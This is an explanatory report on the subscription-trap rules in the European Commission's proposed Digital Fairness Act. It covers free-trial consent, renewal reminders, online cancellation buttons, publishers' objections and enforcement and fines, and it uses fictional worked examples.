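# Subscription traps and online cancellation rules in the Digital Fairness Act

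## How subscription traps work and why the Commission acted

A subscription trap is a recurring contract that people enter without realising it or cannot easily leave. It usually combines a stored payment card, a free or cheap opening period, and automatic renewal, which means the customer keeps paying unless they cancel. No EU rule bans any of these features outright, and most people who hold such subscriptions seem to want them. The problem is that the rest pay for something they did not mean to buy or had meant to cancel.

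On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rules on free trials, renewals and cancellation as part of a much wider consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The Act is not in force because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate and adopt it, and they may change it.

### One customer, from sign-up to exit

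Suppose that a customer, Marta, signs up for an online language course on 1 September 2026. The course is free for 30 days, then costs €60 for the first year and €96 for every year after that. (Marta and the prices are fictional.)

The company asks for her card number before the first lesson. From then on it can take money without asking her again, so Marta will pay unless she decides to cancel. Several traders said that asking for a card keeps out bots and others who would abuse free access, according to Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 7* (2025), a law firm's review of the Commission's evidence. But some customers do not notice at this point that they are starting a subscription. *Subscription traps* (2022), a briefing by the British charity Citizens Advice, reports that 26% of people had signed up to a subscription by accident. Ipsos' *The Digital Fairness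 Act* covers a wider category than subscriptions. In its survey, run for the Commission in 2024, 29% of online shoppers in the EU had come across "free" products with hidden charges in the past year.

Marta takes three lessons, loses interest and forgets to cancel. On 1 October her trial becomes a paid contract, a step called free-to-paid conversion, and the company charges her €60. This seems to be the most expensive point in the sequence, at least in Britain. The UK government's *Consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts regime* estimates that 9.7 million active subscriptions are unwanted, of which 3.6 million rolled over from a free or discounted trial and another 1.3 million renewed automatically. People spend an estimated £1.6 billion a year on unwanted subscriptions, or roughly £165 for each one. But these make up only 5.8% of all active subscriptions, so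 a rule that adds a step for every subscriber would mostly affect subscriptions that people want.

A year later, on 1 October 2027, the contract renews and the company charges Marta €96. She may have forgotten the course and not meant to spend any of that money. Or she may have been happy with it at €60 but not realised that the price would rise by more than half. Consumer lawyers call the second pattern a loyalty trap.

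A consumer who subscribed with a card number and a click may find it harder to cancel when she notices the charge on her bank statement. She may have to search through account menus, phone during office hours, or click through a series of screens asking whether she really wants to abandon her progress. Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users in this way are called dark patterns, and the kind that plays on users' emotions is called confirmshaming. If the company bills monthly, she makes another payment for each month of delay. CPRC, an Australian consumer research centre, surveyed 1,000 people with at least one active subscription for *Subscription trap practices in Australia* (2024). Three quarters had had a bad experience when trying to cancel, almost half had spent longer on it than they intended, and one in ten gave up.

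### Withdrawal and termination

Marta has two legal ways out of the contract, and the date decides which of them is open to her.

Withdrawal lets Marta undo a new contract without giving a reason. The Consumer Rights Directive, an EU law of 2011, normally allows 14 days for it. The period begins when the contract begins, even if the contract opens with a free trial, and the customer normally gets only one such opportunity, as Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, explains. The right therefore does not normally return when the trial becomes a paid subscription or the contract renews. If Marta's contract begins on 1 September 2026, she can withdraw until 15 September. If she withdraws by then, she owes only a sum in proportion to her use of the service, or nothing if she has not used it. Her first payment is not due until 1 October, so the right, which is meant to let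 people reconsider a purchase, ends before she is charged. Some customers never have the right, because providers of streaming, games and other digital content commonly ask them to waive it before the contract starts.

Termination, usually called cancellation, ends a contract for the future but does not undo what has already happened. Under ordinary contract terms, if Marta terminates on 20 September 2026, the course stops when the trial ends and she pays nothing. If she terminates on 20 October 2026, she does not get back the €60 she has already paid, but the contract ends on 30 September 2027 instead of renewing. If she waits until 20 October 2027, after the renewal, what she owes depends on her contract and the country she lives in. She may owe the full €96 for the second year, though in Germany she could in most cases leave with a month's notice.

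EU law requires traders to offer an online withdrawal function, but Freshfields points out that this obligation does not cover later cancellation. On 10 September, Marta can use the withdrawal button that the law requires. Ten days later, she has to cancel by whatever route the company offers, unless her own country's law requires a cancellation button.

### What the Commission found in 2024

The Commission announced in November 2020 that it would look into whether consumer law still worked online, and in May 2022 it began a Fitness Check. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Digital Fairness Fitness Check* (2024) defines this as a comprehensive evaluation of how far a set of EU laws has achieved its objectives. This one examined three laws for the period 2017 to 2023: the Consumer Rights Directive, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading and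 aggressive selling, and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. Each member state writes its own law to carry out a directive, so one EU text becomes 27 national versions. A regulation, by contrast, applies directly and in the same words in every member state.

The European Commission published the results on 3 October 2024. The summary, *Fitness Check of EU consumer law on digital fairness* (2024), concluded that the three directives remained relevant but had only partly achieved their aims online. It listed the cancellation and renewal of digital subscriptions among the problems. It put the harm to consumers from problems in the digital environment at €7.9 billion a year, which it called a conservative figure, though this covers far more than subscriptions.

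The evidence included a consumer survey, in which 51% of participants had bought, used, renewed or cancelled a digital subscription in the preceding year and 33% had started a free trial. The Commission also ran a public consultation, in which people chose whether to take part. The figures on subscription problems come from the survey and the consultation, and for several it is unclear which of the two produced them. Freshfields and Inside Privacy both summarise the figures, but neither gives the survey's sample size, the countries it covered or its recruitment method.

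| Stage | Share | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial | 90% | Had to give payment details up front (public consultation) |
| Free trial | 29% | Trials often became paid subscriptions without their being aware of it |
| Renewal | 62% | An inactive subscription renewed without a reminder (public consultation) |
| Renewal | 44% | Paid for extra months they had not intended to pay for |
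| Renewal | 40% | Met an unexpected price rise after a promotional period |
| Withdrawal | 44% | Found it difficult to tell the trader that they were withdrawing |
| Cancellation | 69% | Found it technically difficult to cancel |
| Cancellation | 55% | Met obstacles that they thought the trader had put there on purpose |
| Cancellation | 54% | Received no confirmation that the contract had ended |
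| Cancellation | 34% | Could cancel only after a long period, although they paid monthly |

The table does not show that 69% of Europeans struggle to cancel subscriptions. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer a public consultation, which probably inflates the 62% and 90% figures. Freshfields advises taking all of these statistics "with a grain of salt", because they rest mainly on opinion and a consumer who finds a process difficult may simply lack practice with websites. The Commission itself asked readers to bear in mind the limits of its evidence.

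Self-reported answers arguably do not all deserve the same discount. Whether a process was "difficult" is a judgment, but people can report more or less accurately whether a confirmation arrived or whether a company demanded a card number before the trial. The British and Australian figures point in the same direction, although they too rely largely on consumers' own reports.

The two law firms describe the 44% who paid for extra months differently. According to Freshfields, they did not know that their subscription would renew. Inside Privacy reports that they intended to cancel but extended it anyway, and attributes this to a lack of reminders. People who don't know a renewal is coming need to be told, but those who know and keep putting off cancelling might need a different remedy, such as a contract that lapses by default.

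According to the Commission, the existing directives could not deal with subscription traps because they rely on broad principles that companies cannot easily turn into design decisions. Under its own guidance, cancelling should be as easy as subscribing, but the guidance is not binding and does not specify how many screens or clicks would meet that standard. Meanwhile, countries such as Germany and France had begun to write their own rules on cancelling and renewing, so a company selling across the EU faced different requirements in each market. Freshfields agrees that the rules are fragmented but suggests that existing law might protect consumers well enough if authorities enforced it consistently. The Commission's findings partly support this, since they list insufficient enforcement among the reasons for the directives' limited effect, but better enforcement would still leave companies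 unsure what "as easy as subscribing" means for their own websites.

### From the consultation to the proposal

The political decision to legislate came in a mission letter that the Commission's president sent to the incoming consumer commissioner on 17 September 2024, about two weeks before the evidence from the Fitness Check was public. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and online profiling as the subjects of that mandate, but not subscriptions. Subscriptions appear to have entered the proposal through the Fitness Check, which had found shortcomings in consumer law that the proposal is meant to address.

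The European Commission consulted the public from 17 July to 24 October 2025 and received 3,341 responses, according to its *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Officials removed 14 and separately analysed another 1,594 that seemed to come from a single organised campaign, leaving 1,733. Of these, 72% wanted new binding rules on dark patterns. On digital contracts, the heading that covers subscriptions, only 27% wanted such rules, while 23% wanted more effective enforcement (respondents could tick several answers) and 52% had no opinion or did not know.

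Many respondents may have answered only the topics they came for, so the low support for binding rules on digital contracts does not necessarily show a weak mandate for subscription rules. Support for binding rules was between 68% and 72% on each of the first five topics. It fell to about a quarter on pricing, the sixth topic, and stayed there for digital contracts, the seventh. More than half of respondents expressed no view on either, and only 7% said that digital contracts needed no action.

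Among the 709 respondents who wanted the EU to act on digital contracts, at least 61% supported each measure on the Commission's list. Between 69% and 84% of the small and medium-sized firms in this group backed each measure except special rules on automated contracting. Support among large companies and business associations ranged from 11% to 22%. These groups are small (there were 32 smaller firms, for instance), and the Commission warns that the responses do not represent the EU population. Nearly two in five of the consumers who took part lived in the Netherlands.

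The Commission adopted the proposal on 11 November 2026, together with a directive to simplify consumer law and a revision of the rules under which national consumer authorities cooperate. According to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a German news agency report from the same day, the Commission expects the whole package to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That estimate includes the measures on dark patterns, pricing, influencers and enforcement, and the report gives no separate figure for subscriptions. Two years earlier, the Commission had estimated the harm to consumers at €7.9 billion a year. A law cannot save people more than they are losing, so the two estimates must differ in what they count, the period they cover or how cautiously officials made them.

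The proposal would require traders to remind customers and get their active acceptance before a free trial becomes a paid contract (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*). If Marta ignored the reminder, the company could not charge her the €60 on 1 October. Separate articles would cover reminders before automatic renewal and ways to end a contract, so that customers who chose to pay would hear about the next renewal and find it easier to leave.

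## What the proposal would require for trials, renewals and cancellation

The proposal has separate rules for free trials, renewals and cancellation. A customer who ignored the reminder at the end of a free trial would pay nothing, while one who ignored a renewal reminder would go on paying. The Commission's 2025 consultation had treated automatic renewals and free trials together, as one of four topics under digital contracts (Osborne Clarke, 2025).

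*Was bringt der EU-Digital-Fairness-Act?* (Markus, 2026), a guide for website owners from the German web host Goneo, places trials and renewals under Articles 20 to 22, and termination, withdrawal and human support under Articles 23 to 25. Commentators agree on traders' basic duties, but often leave unclear when or how traders would have to carry them out. Their accounts give no number of days for a reminder, no list of what it must contain and no maximum number of steps for cancelling.

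### Who would have to comply

The Digital Fairness Act's full title refers to fair practices "in the offline and digital single market". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls the short title a misnomer because it understates the Act's scope. Markus also reads the draft as covering all sales to consumers, online and offline, and adds that a company's size would mainly affect the penalties it faces. A trader based outside the EU would have to comply if it targeted EU consumers. The rules would not protect someone who subscribes to software for their business, because EU law does not treat them as a consumer.

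Individual articles of the Act may not have the same scope as the Act as a whole. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU moves to outlaw dark patterns and subscription traps*, a report for the technology news site The Next Web, describes the termination button as applying to every online subscription. A person who signs a gym contract at the front desk might therefore receive renewal reminders but have no right to a button. Alternatively, the button might be compulsory for any gym that also sells memberships on its website. The published accounts do not cover paper contracts, which are still common for gyms and printed newspapers.

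The accounts also mention few exceptions. The existing derogations for financial services, immovable property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions would survive, according to *The Digital Fairness Act: What the Commission's Proposal Would Change* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). Under the 2005 directive, these derogations let member states set stricter rules than the EU's in those fields, so they would not exempt an insurer, for example, from the EU rules. None of the accounts mentions an exemption for small firms, cheap subscriptions or the press, and publishers' protests on the day of the proposal suggest that the press did not get one.

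### Free trials

Article 20 of the draft would require traders to send a reminder before a free trial ends and to obtain the customer's active acceptance of the paid contract. At present, customers usually agree to both the free period and the paid contract when they sign up. Under the draft, the trader could not charge a customer who did nothing.

Nordqvist contrasts two ways of running a 14-day trial. In one, the company takes a card number on the first day and charges it automatically on the fifteenth. In the other, it switches off the paid features until the customer sees the price and chooses to continue. The draft would ban the automatic charge but apparently not the request for a card number. A company could therefore still ask for a card to keep out bots, but it would need the customer's separate consent before charging it.

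The draft does not seem to specify what happens to the service when a customer ignores the reminder. The company could presumably close the account, move the customer to a free version or extend the trial at its own expense. Some people who wanted to continue would miss the message and lose access, and since most subscribers want their subscriptions, this could affect many customers. But they could usually fix the problem easily. A language learner who wants to continue will open the app, find the lessons locked and subscribe. Under the present default, a learner who has lost interest has no reason to open the app and may discover the charge only on a bank statement.

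This argument is weaker for services that run in the background. Someone whose online backup lapsed after a trial might not notice until their laptop failed, and the lost photographs could be worth far more to them than the subscription. A single email is probably not enough for such services, and a careful company would send several reminders or keep the stored files for a while after the trial.

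Article 20 would change very little if a trader could collect the customer's acceptance at sign-up with one more box to tick. Bergmann (2026) writes in *EU plant Digital Fairness Act*, an article on the German news site Apfelpage, that a trial would become a paid contract only if the customer had first received a reminder and then expressly agreed. That order seems to rule out acceptance at sign-up, but it does not by itself rule out a reminder sent an hour later, while the customer is still enthusiastic, with the acceptance button in the same message. A minimum interval would close this gap, but none of the accounts mentions one.

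Companies would also have some freedom in how they asked. An app could block the next lesson with a large button marked "Keep learning", and a customer might press it without realising that it cost €60. Article 10 of the draft should cover the worst cases, because it would prohibit interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An authority would have to judge, case by case, the many designs that fall between that button and a plain statement of the price.

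Article 20 may not cover introductory offers that are cheap but not free. Nordqvist, Stanciuc and Markus all describe it as a rule about free trials. If the wording is that narrow, a company could charge €1 for the first month and move the customer to the full price without asking again, because the customer would already have a paid contract. The renewal rules might still apply, but they would require only a reminder. Publishers already use discounted trials alongside free ones. The British estimate that 3.6 million unwanted subscriptions began with a trial combines free and discounted trials, so it doesn't show how many a rule on free trials alone would prevent.

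The Commission chose the opposite default for addictive design, which the Act also covers. Endless scrolling, autoplay and daily streaks would stay on until the user switched them off. According to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained that many adults like such features, for instance streaks that help them exercise or learn a language. One could say the same of subscriptions, but with trials the wrong default costs money and the trader has to ask only once. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that the off switch for addictive features will become another cookie banner, which people face whenever they open a site or app. A single question at the end of a trial is less likely to wear people out, though someone who starts a new trial every week may click through it.

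### If a trader charges without acceptance

Under Article 5(4)(c) of the draft, any breach of the new chapter on digital fairness would be unfair in itself, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. To act against a company that charged a customer's card when a trial ended, an authority would only have to show that the company had sent no reminder or obtained no acceptance. It would not have to meet the general test in the 2005 directive, which requires it to show that a practice falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the decisions of an average consumer. Companies would have good reason to keep records of reminders and acceptances, and in the largest cross-border cases they would risk a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

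Nordqvist and Bergmann describe Article 20 differently, and the difference affects whether customers can get their money back. Nordqvist describes a duty on the trader to remind the customer and obtain acceptance, whereas Bergmann says the trial does not become a paid contract without both steps. If Bergmann is right, the customer owes nothing and can demand a refund because no contract exists. If Article 20 only regulates the trader's behaviour, skipping these steps breaks the law, but the status of the contract depends on other rules.

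The European Commission's explanatory memorandum gives some reason to expect the weaker version. It says that the draft deals with fairness in contracts "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning conduct by businesses towards consumers. The directive that the draft would replace leaves the validity of contracts to other laws. It entitles consumers harmed by unfair practices to remedies, which can include compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract, and according to the blog, the new rules are expected to connect to these remedies. But customers have to claim them, and few people will go to court over €60. A sentence in Article 20 stating that the customer is not bound would probably help them more than a larger fine.

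### Renewals

Before a subscription renewed automatically, the trader would have to remind the customer. Bergmann writes of a notice before every automatic renewal, Stanciuc of renewals that come with reminders, and Nordqvist of separate articles on reminders for automatic extensions. Such a duty implies that automatic renewal would remain legal. According to epd medien, the Commission's plans include a ban on unwanted automatic renewals, but none of the accounts that go through the rules on subscriptions describes such a ban.

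The word "ban" could still be accurate in a narrower sense. If a missing reminder is unfair in itself, then renewing a contract without one is prohibited. The agency may also have been referring to free trials, where a customer's silence would no longer be enough to start a paid subscription. But under the rule as these accounts describe it, an unwanted renewal would still be lawful if the customer received the reminder, meant to cancel and forgot.

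A reminder would help the consumers Freshfields describes, who paid for extra months because they did not know about the renewal. It might also prompt some of the people in Inside Privacy's account, who had meant to cancel, to do so, but the rest would go on paying. The Commission has in effect given people who forget a trial a stronger remedy than people who forget a renewal. This is defensible because a customer who has already paid for a year has shown more interest than someone who has paid nothing, though the argument is weaker if the customer stopped using the service ten months ago.

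A reminder also has to arrive at a useful time. If a contract runs until 14 March and requires a month's notice to cancel, a reminder on 7 March would come too late to avoid the charge, and one in September would leave the customer six months in which to forget again. A sensible rule would count back from the last day for cancelling, which may be well before the charge, but the accounts of the draft give neither a number of days nor a starting point. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres that helps people with cross-border complaints, had asked for timely renewal notices across all member states, and whether the draft meets that request depends on the missing number of days.

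The same is true of the reminder's content. To decide whether to renew, a customer needs to know the renewal date, the new price, the last day for cancelling and where to cancel. The Consumer Rights Directive already requires traders to give clear information about duration, renewal and termination, but only before the contract begins. Marta, the customer with the language course, would have read about her increase from €60 to €96 more than a year before she had to pay it. Requiring the reminder to state the new price, rather than just "your subscription will renew soon", would help with the loyalty trap as well as with forgetting.

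Industry had objected to detailed rules on reminders well before the proposal. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, said that reminders before renewal were already standard practice in the digital sector and urged caution about prescribing their form and frequency. It warned of notification fatigue, particularly if reminders also covered monthly subscriptions. If "every automatic renewal" includes monthly ones, a household with five monthly subscriptions would receive 60 reminders a year, and most people would soon stop reading them. One reminder every six or twelve months would alert people to most forgotten subscriptions with far fewer notifications, although a forgetful customer would pay for a few more months before being reminded.

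DIGITALEUROPE says reminders are standard, but 62% of respondents to the public consultation reported a renewal without one. Both could be partly right, since the 62% figure is probably inflated and some people may have overlooked an email the company did send. If reminders are standard, most digital companies would have little to change, and the rule would mainly affect those that have chosen not to send them.

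App stores make it less clear who must send the reminder. DIGITALEUROPE points out that the notice might come from the app's provider or from the store or payment provider that handles the money. Customers could get two notices about one renewal, which would add to the fatigue, or none if each company relied on the other. The accounts of the proposal refer only to "traders", which can include both the app's provider and the store.

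None of the accounts of the draft mentions a right to leave a contract after it renews. German law gives customers this right in most cases. If the accounts are complete, the omission would matter most to people who missed the renewal reminder, because their ability to leave would depend entirely on the contract terms and national law.

### Cancellation

The trader would have to provide a way to cancel the contract online. Stanciuc describes a termination button on every online subscription that would let customers cancel in a few clicks, and Bergmann also writes of a few clicks. By day 15 of Marta's contract, the law no longer guaranteed her a button, and this requirement would close that gap.

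ECC-Net had asked for something more exact, a simple mechanism for terminating any online subscription in no more than two to three clicks, modelled on the withdrawal function and the cancellation buttons in Germany and France. The withdrawal function shows that this is possible, because the customer presses a button, gives or confirms their name and the contract, and presses a second button to confirm. With the steps that companies commonly add, a customer might have to open the account menu, press the cancellation button, choose a reason from a list, decline a discount, enter a code from a text message and confirm. A company might describe these six steps as "a few", although they are twice ECC-Net's maximum.

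Under the Commission's current guidance, leaving should be as easy as joining. ECC-Net's fixed limit on clicks would be looser than that standard for a subscription that takes one tap to join, and much stricter for an insurance policy that takes a dozen screens to buy. The advantage of a fixed limit is that a company or an authority can check it by counting. But people can get through three clear screens more easily than one screen on which the exit is a line of grey text, so the limit would still need a rule on design.

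Some extra steps protect the customer. When the EU was preparing the withdrawal function, DIGITALEUROPE mentioned confirmation links and one-time passwords, because bots or malicious people could otherwise use the button to withdraw from other people's contracts. An angry former partner could misuse a cancellation button in the same way. The association also noted that one contract may cover several products. A customer with a bundle of broadband, television and a mobile phone may want to drop only the television, and a button that ended everything would serve them badly. These are reasons to allow a security check and a choice of products, but they do not justify a survey.

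The ban on deceptive design would mostly determine whether a company could still make a retention offer, such as three months at half price. None of the accounts reports a specific rule on such offers. The draft's blacklist contains ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including pop-ups that keep nagging the user. A single offer that the customer can refuse with one click would therefore probably remain legal, and some customers would welcome it because they are leaving over the price. Repeating the offer after a refusal comes close to nagging, and hiding the "continue cancelling" link would probably break the general ban in Article 10.

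The Commission could settle some of these cases later, because Article 10(3) would let it add to or modify the blacklist through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers written into a law. If companies responded to the new button with ever longer series of offers, the Commission could blacklist the practice without waiting years for a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute about the limits of this power, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council.

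Article 25 would require companies to let customers reach a human being, but Markus and Bergmann describe the requirement differently. Markus says it would apply when a chatbot or a page of frequently asked questions had not helped the customer, while Bergmann says a person must be available on request. Under Markus's version, a company could make customers try the automated channels first. It is also unclear whether a person would have to be available at 22:40 on the evening before a renewal, which is when Markus imagines a customer trying to cancel a streaming service. A working cancellation button would solve that customer's problem without any staff. Contact with a human being would need to remain optional, because a phone conversation with a trained salesperson is itself a common obstacle to cancelling.

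Markus expects websites to have clear buttons for both termination and withdrawal, but consumers could press the wrong one. Suppose someone buys a year's subscription for €120 without a trial and changes their mind on day ten. Withdrawal would return most or all of the money, while termination would return none. A person who wants to get out is likely to press whichever button says "cancel". Traders could prevent this mistake by offering a single button that automatically applied whichever option was better for the consumer, but none of the accounts mentions a duty to do so.

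BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, also raises withdrawal in its recommendations on video games. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks the EU to make clear that consumer law, including the right of withdrawal, covers all in-app purchases. These can include subscriptions, such as monthly membership of a game. A termination button would stop the next payment for such a subscription but would not undo the first, so it would provide only part of what BEUC wants.

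### A €120 subscription from trial to exit

The following example compares the rules on a single contract, assuming that Parliament and the Council pass the Act unchanged and that it applies by 2030 (Markus thinks 2029 is realistic). Jonas, a fictional consumer like Marta, starts a 14-day free trial of a photo-editing service on 1 March 2030. After the trial, the service costs €120 a year, payable in advance.

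The company sends him a reminder during the trial, and on 13 March he accepts the paid contract. On 15 March it charges him €120. In early 2031 it reminds him that the contract is about to renew. He ignores the message, and on 15 March the company charges him another €120. On 20 May he realises that he has not edited a photograph since Christmas, presses the cancellation button and receives a confirmation. The contract ends on 14 March 2032. He has paid €240, the same as he would have paid under the old rules, because he did not use either of the two chances to stop that the new rules gave him. They did make cancelling quicker.

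The outcome changes if he behaves differently. The table assumes ordinary contract terms, no right under national law to end the contract early, and a trader that currently sends no reminders.

| What Jonas does | Pays without the new rules | Would pay under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets the trial and notices the charges on 20 May 2031 | €240 | €0 |
| Wants the first year, then cancels only if something reminds him | €240 | €120 |
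| Wants the first year, ignores the reminder and cancels on 20 May 2031 | €240 | €240 |

Article 20 would help Jonas most, because it would protect him even if he never read an email. The renewal rule would save him €120 if he read the message and acted on it. The button would save him no money in the third case, because he presses it after the second payment. It would save money sooner on a monthly contract, where each month of failed attempts to cancel costs another payment.

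A right to leave after renewal would change the third row. If Jonas could end the contract on 20 May 2031 and recover the price of the unused days, he would have used 67 of the 366 days in his second year and would get back about €98, most of his second payment. Such refunds would go to people for whom the reminder had failed.

Another open question is when Jonas's right of withdrawal would end. His contract began on 1 March 2030, so under the present rules he could withdraw until the end of 15 March. The company charges him that day, which leaves him a few hours to notice the payment and withdraw. Under the proposal, however, he makes a second decision on 13 March. If his acceptance counts as a new contract, a new 14-day period could begin and run until 27 March. If it only confirms the old contract, he would still have until 15 March. The existing rule of a single withdrawal period developed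 around trials that become paid subscriptions unless the consumer cancels, so it may not settle what happens when the consumer expressly agrees to continue.

### The press publishers' objection

Two German publishers' associations, the BDZV for newspapers and digital publishers and the MVFP for magazines, criticised the draft on the day it appeared. According to epd medien, they called it a dangerous restriction of the digital press's business models. They said that new bureaucratic duties to inform customers and bans on successful subscription designs would damage digital subscriptions, and that the Commission apparently attached little importance to keeping a free and independent press.

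European publishers had made the case in more detail a year earlier. News Media Europe (2025) said that free or discounted trials are an important way to win readers because people can try a news service before they pay for it. It also defended personalised prices and promotions by citing the freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EMMA and ENPA (2025), the associations of European magazine and newspaper publishers, asked the Commission to refrain from any horizontal measures (rules that apply to all industries) that would affect the press's business models. They argued that democracy needs a free press, which in turn needs viable business models.

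The draft would not stop a newspaper from offering a free month. It would stop the newspaper from charging readers who had not said yes when the month ended, and the effect on revenue depends on who those readers are. Suppose that 500 readers of a regional paper pass silently from a trial to a subscription at €120 a year, which brings in €60,000. Of these, 300 want the paper and 200 have forgotten about it. Under Article 20, all 200 would drop out, and perhaps one in ten of the 300 would miss the reminder and drop out too. The paper would keep 270 subscribers and €32,400. (All these numbers are invented.)

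The paper has lost €27,600, nearly half its income from these trials, so the publishers are right that the rule could hurt them. But €24,000 of that came from people who did not want to buy anything. The law should try to avoid the remaining €3,600 loss, which the paper can also help reduce. Readers who want the paper will presumably open it again, find the articles locked and see an offer to subscribe. Nordqvist notes that a company that now measures success by how many trials turn into payments would have to count confirmations instead. The company would probably learn more about what its readers think of it.

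The publishers could answer that journalism is different from photo editing. When a newspaper exposes a corrupt mayor, people who never subscribed also benefit, so the public loses something if the paper closes, however it was funded. This is a serious argument for supporting newspapers, but it is harder to see why the support should come from readers who forgot to cancel. Some of them have little money, and they weren't thinking about local democracy, just as a forgetful Jonas wasn't thinking about photo editing. Governments can help the press through subsidies or lower taxes, which spread the cost more widely and are visible to voters.

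The publishers have a weaker case on renewals, since the contract would still continue unless the reader acted. The new duty is to send a message that DIGITALEUROPE considers standard in the digital sector. The cost of building the new screens and keeping the records may be a better objection, at least for small papers. Markus argues that large corporations have lawyers and developers who can make such changes quickly, while small businesses have to buy advice and software, which takes a bigger share of their margins. That argument would support a longer transition or a free standard template for small traders more than an exemption for the press.

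Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed uniform EU rules but said the draft would add obligations and bureaucracy without decisively improving consumer protection. It wanted authorities to enforce existing rules more consistently, above all against sellers from outside the EU. This argument is not very persuasive for free trials, because a company that properly discloses the price at sign-up can already charge a customer who has forgotten the trial without breaking any EU rule, and better enforcement would not change that. The argument is more persuasive for cancellation, because the Commission already regards many of the worst obstacles as unfair.

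## How the proposal would be enforced and what could change

Bitkom's demand for better enforcement faces a legal obstacle. National authorities enforce EU consumer law, and the Commission helps them coordinate action against companies that operate in several countries. The Commission cannot enforce these rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

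The Commission wants the power to fine companies directly in the largest cases. It can only enforce rules that apply directly, so it needs a regulation instead of the present directive, which works through 27 national laws. The Commission's explanatory memorandum calls this change a "legal precondition" for central enforcement. It also argues that a single text would reduce differences between countries, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes enforcement as the more important reason.

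### What an authority would have to prove

Suppose an online backup service renews its annual plan for €80 without sending customers a reminder, although its sign-up page clearly stated that the plan would renew. Under the current directive, an authority that objected would have to argue about professional diligence and the average consumer. The company could answer that it hid nothing, that a reasonably attentive adult can keep track of a renewal date, and that most customers wanted to keep their files. Both sides might commission surveys, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

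Under Article 5(4)(c) of the proposal, the case would depend on whether the company sent the reminder. The authority could ask for the company's email records, and the clear sign-up page would not be a defence.

A year before the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) warned that reversing the burden of proof would push companies into defensive over-compliance. Under Article 5(4)(c), the authority would still have to show that the reminder was missing, so the burden is not reversed. But a company without records would struggle to contradict customers who said they had received nothing.

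The shortcut is less useful for cancellation. An authority can easily check whether a company sent a reminder or whether its website has a cancellation button. But if the button leads to five more screens, the authority has to assess those screens, and it would probably use the rules on dark patterns to do so.

### Cancellation screens

A customer who presses "cancel" might see a large blue button marked "Keep my benefits" above a line of small grey text that continues the cancellation. Under Article 10's general ban on deceptive design, an authority would have to show that this screen was likely to deceive or manipulate customers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, but it would not need to find a customer who had pressed the button by mistake. It could perhaps test the screen on people who wanted to leave. The case could require much the same argument as one under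 the present directive.

The blacklist would avoid that argument for the ten patterns on it. Two days before the proposal, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentioned free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions among the traps the Act would ban. The entry most relevant to cancellation is probably the one on nagging. Alexandre Roure, head of policy at CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, describes it as a ban on repeatedly prompting users to reconsider a choice. A company that offers a departing customer half price, then a free month, and then asks whether she is sure has prompted her three times, which would probably be illegal on Roure's reading.

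In CCIA's press release *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), Roure objects that the ban could also catch reminders to switch on multi-factor authentication, check security warnings or review privacy settings. Subscriptions raise a similar problem. When a customer declines to continue after a trial, a backup service might warn her several times that her files will be deleted. The service is then asking her to reconsider, but she may welcome the warnings. Parliament and the Council could deal with both cases by exempting security messages and plain notices about what a customer is about to lose, so the objection is a good reason to redraft the entry but a weak reason to drop it.

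Article 29 may matter more for cancellation than the blacklist. It would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter, according to an overview of the provisions by Sibony and colleagues. Suppose a company provides the cancellation button but shows it only to customers who are logged in, and takes two days to send a new password. None of the screens is deceptive, so Article 10 might not apply. An authority could still argue that the delay undermines the duty to let customers cancel online.

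### Who would investigate, and how much they could fine

National authorities would probably continue to handle most cases. Article 30(4) would let the Commission investigate and act on "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", using powers in a new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, COM(2026) 1120. The current regulation, from 2017, defines these as infringements likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps that definition, national authorities would still handle the case of a company that trapped a million customers in subscriptions in Germany and Austria alone.

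The companion regulation would also set timelines for key steps in joint national cases and improve the coordination of penalties, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). Companies based outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU to cooperate with the authorities.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law would still have to allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned.

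Suppose a fitness app earns €500 million a year worldwide, including €200 million in the EU, where it operates in 20 countries. When a trial ends, the app charges the customer without asking first.

| Who acts | Turnover that counts | Rate | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities in Germany, France and the Netherlands | €120 million | 4% | €4.8 million |
| Authorities in all 20 countries | €200 million | 4% | €8 million |
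| The Commission | €500 million | 6% | €30 million |

(The national rows assume that each country sets the lowest maximum the Act would allow.)

The Commission's maximum fine is 3.75 times the combined maximum for all 20 countries. The higher rate multiplies the maximum by 1.5, and counting worldwide turnover multiplies it by 2.5. A company that sold only within the EU would therefore see a much smaller increase than one with most of its customers in America or Asia.

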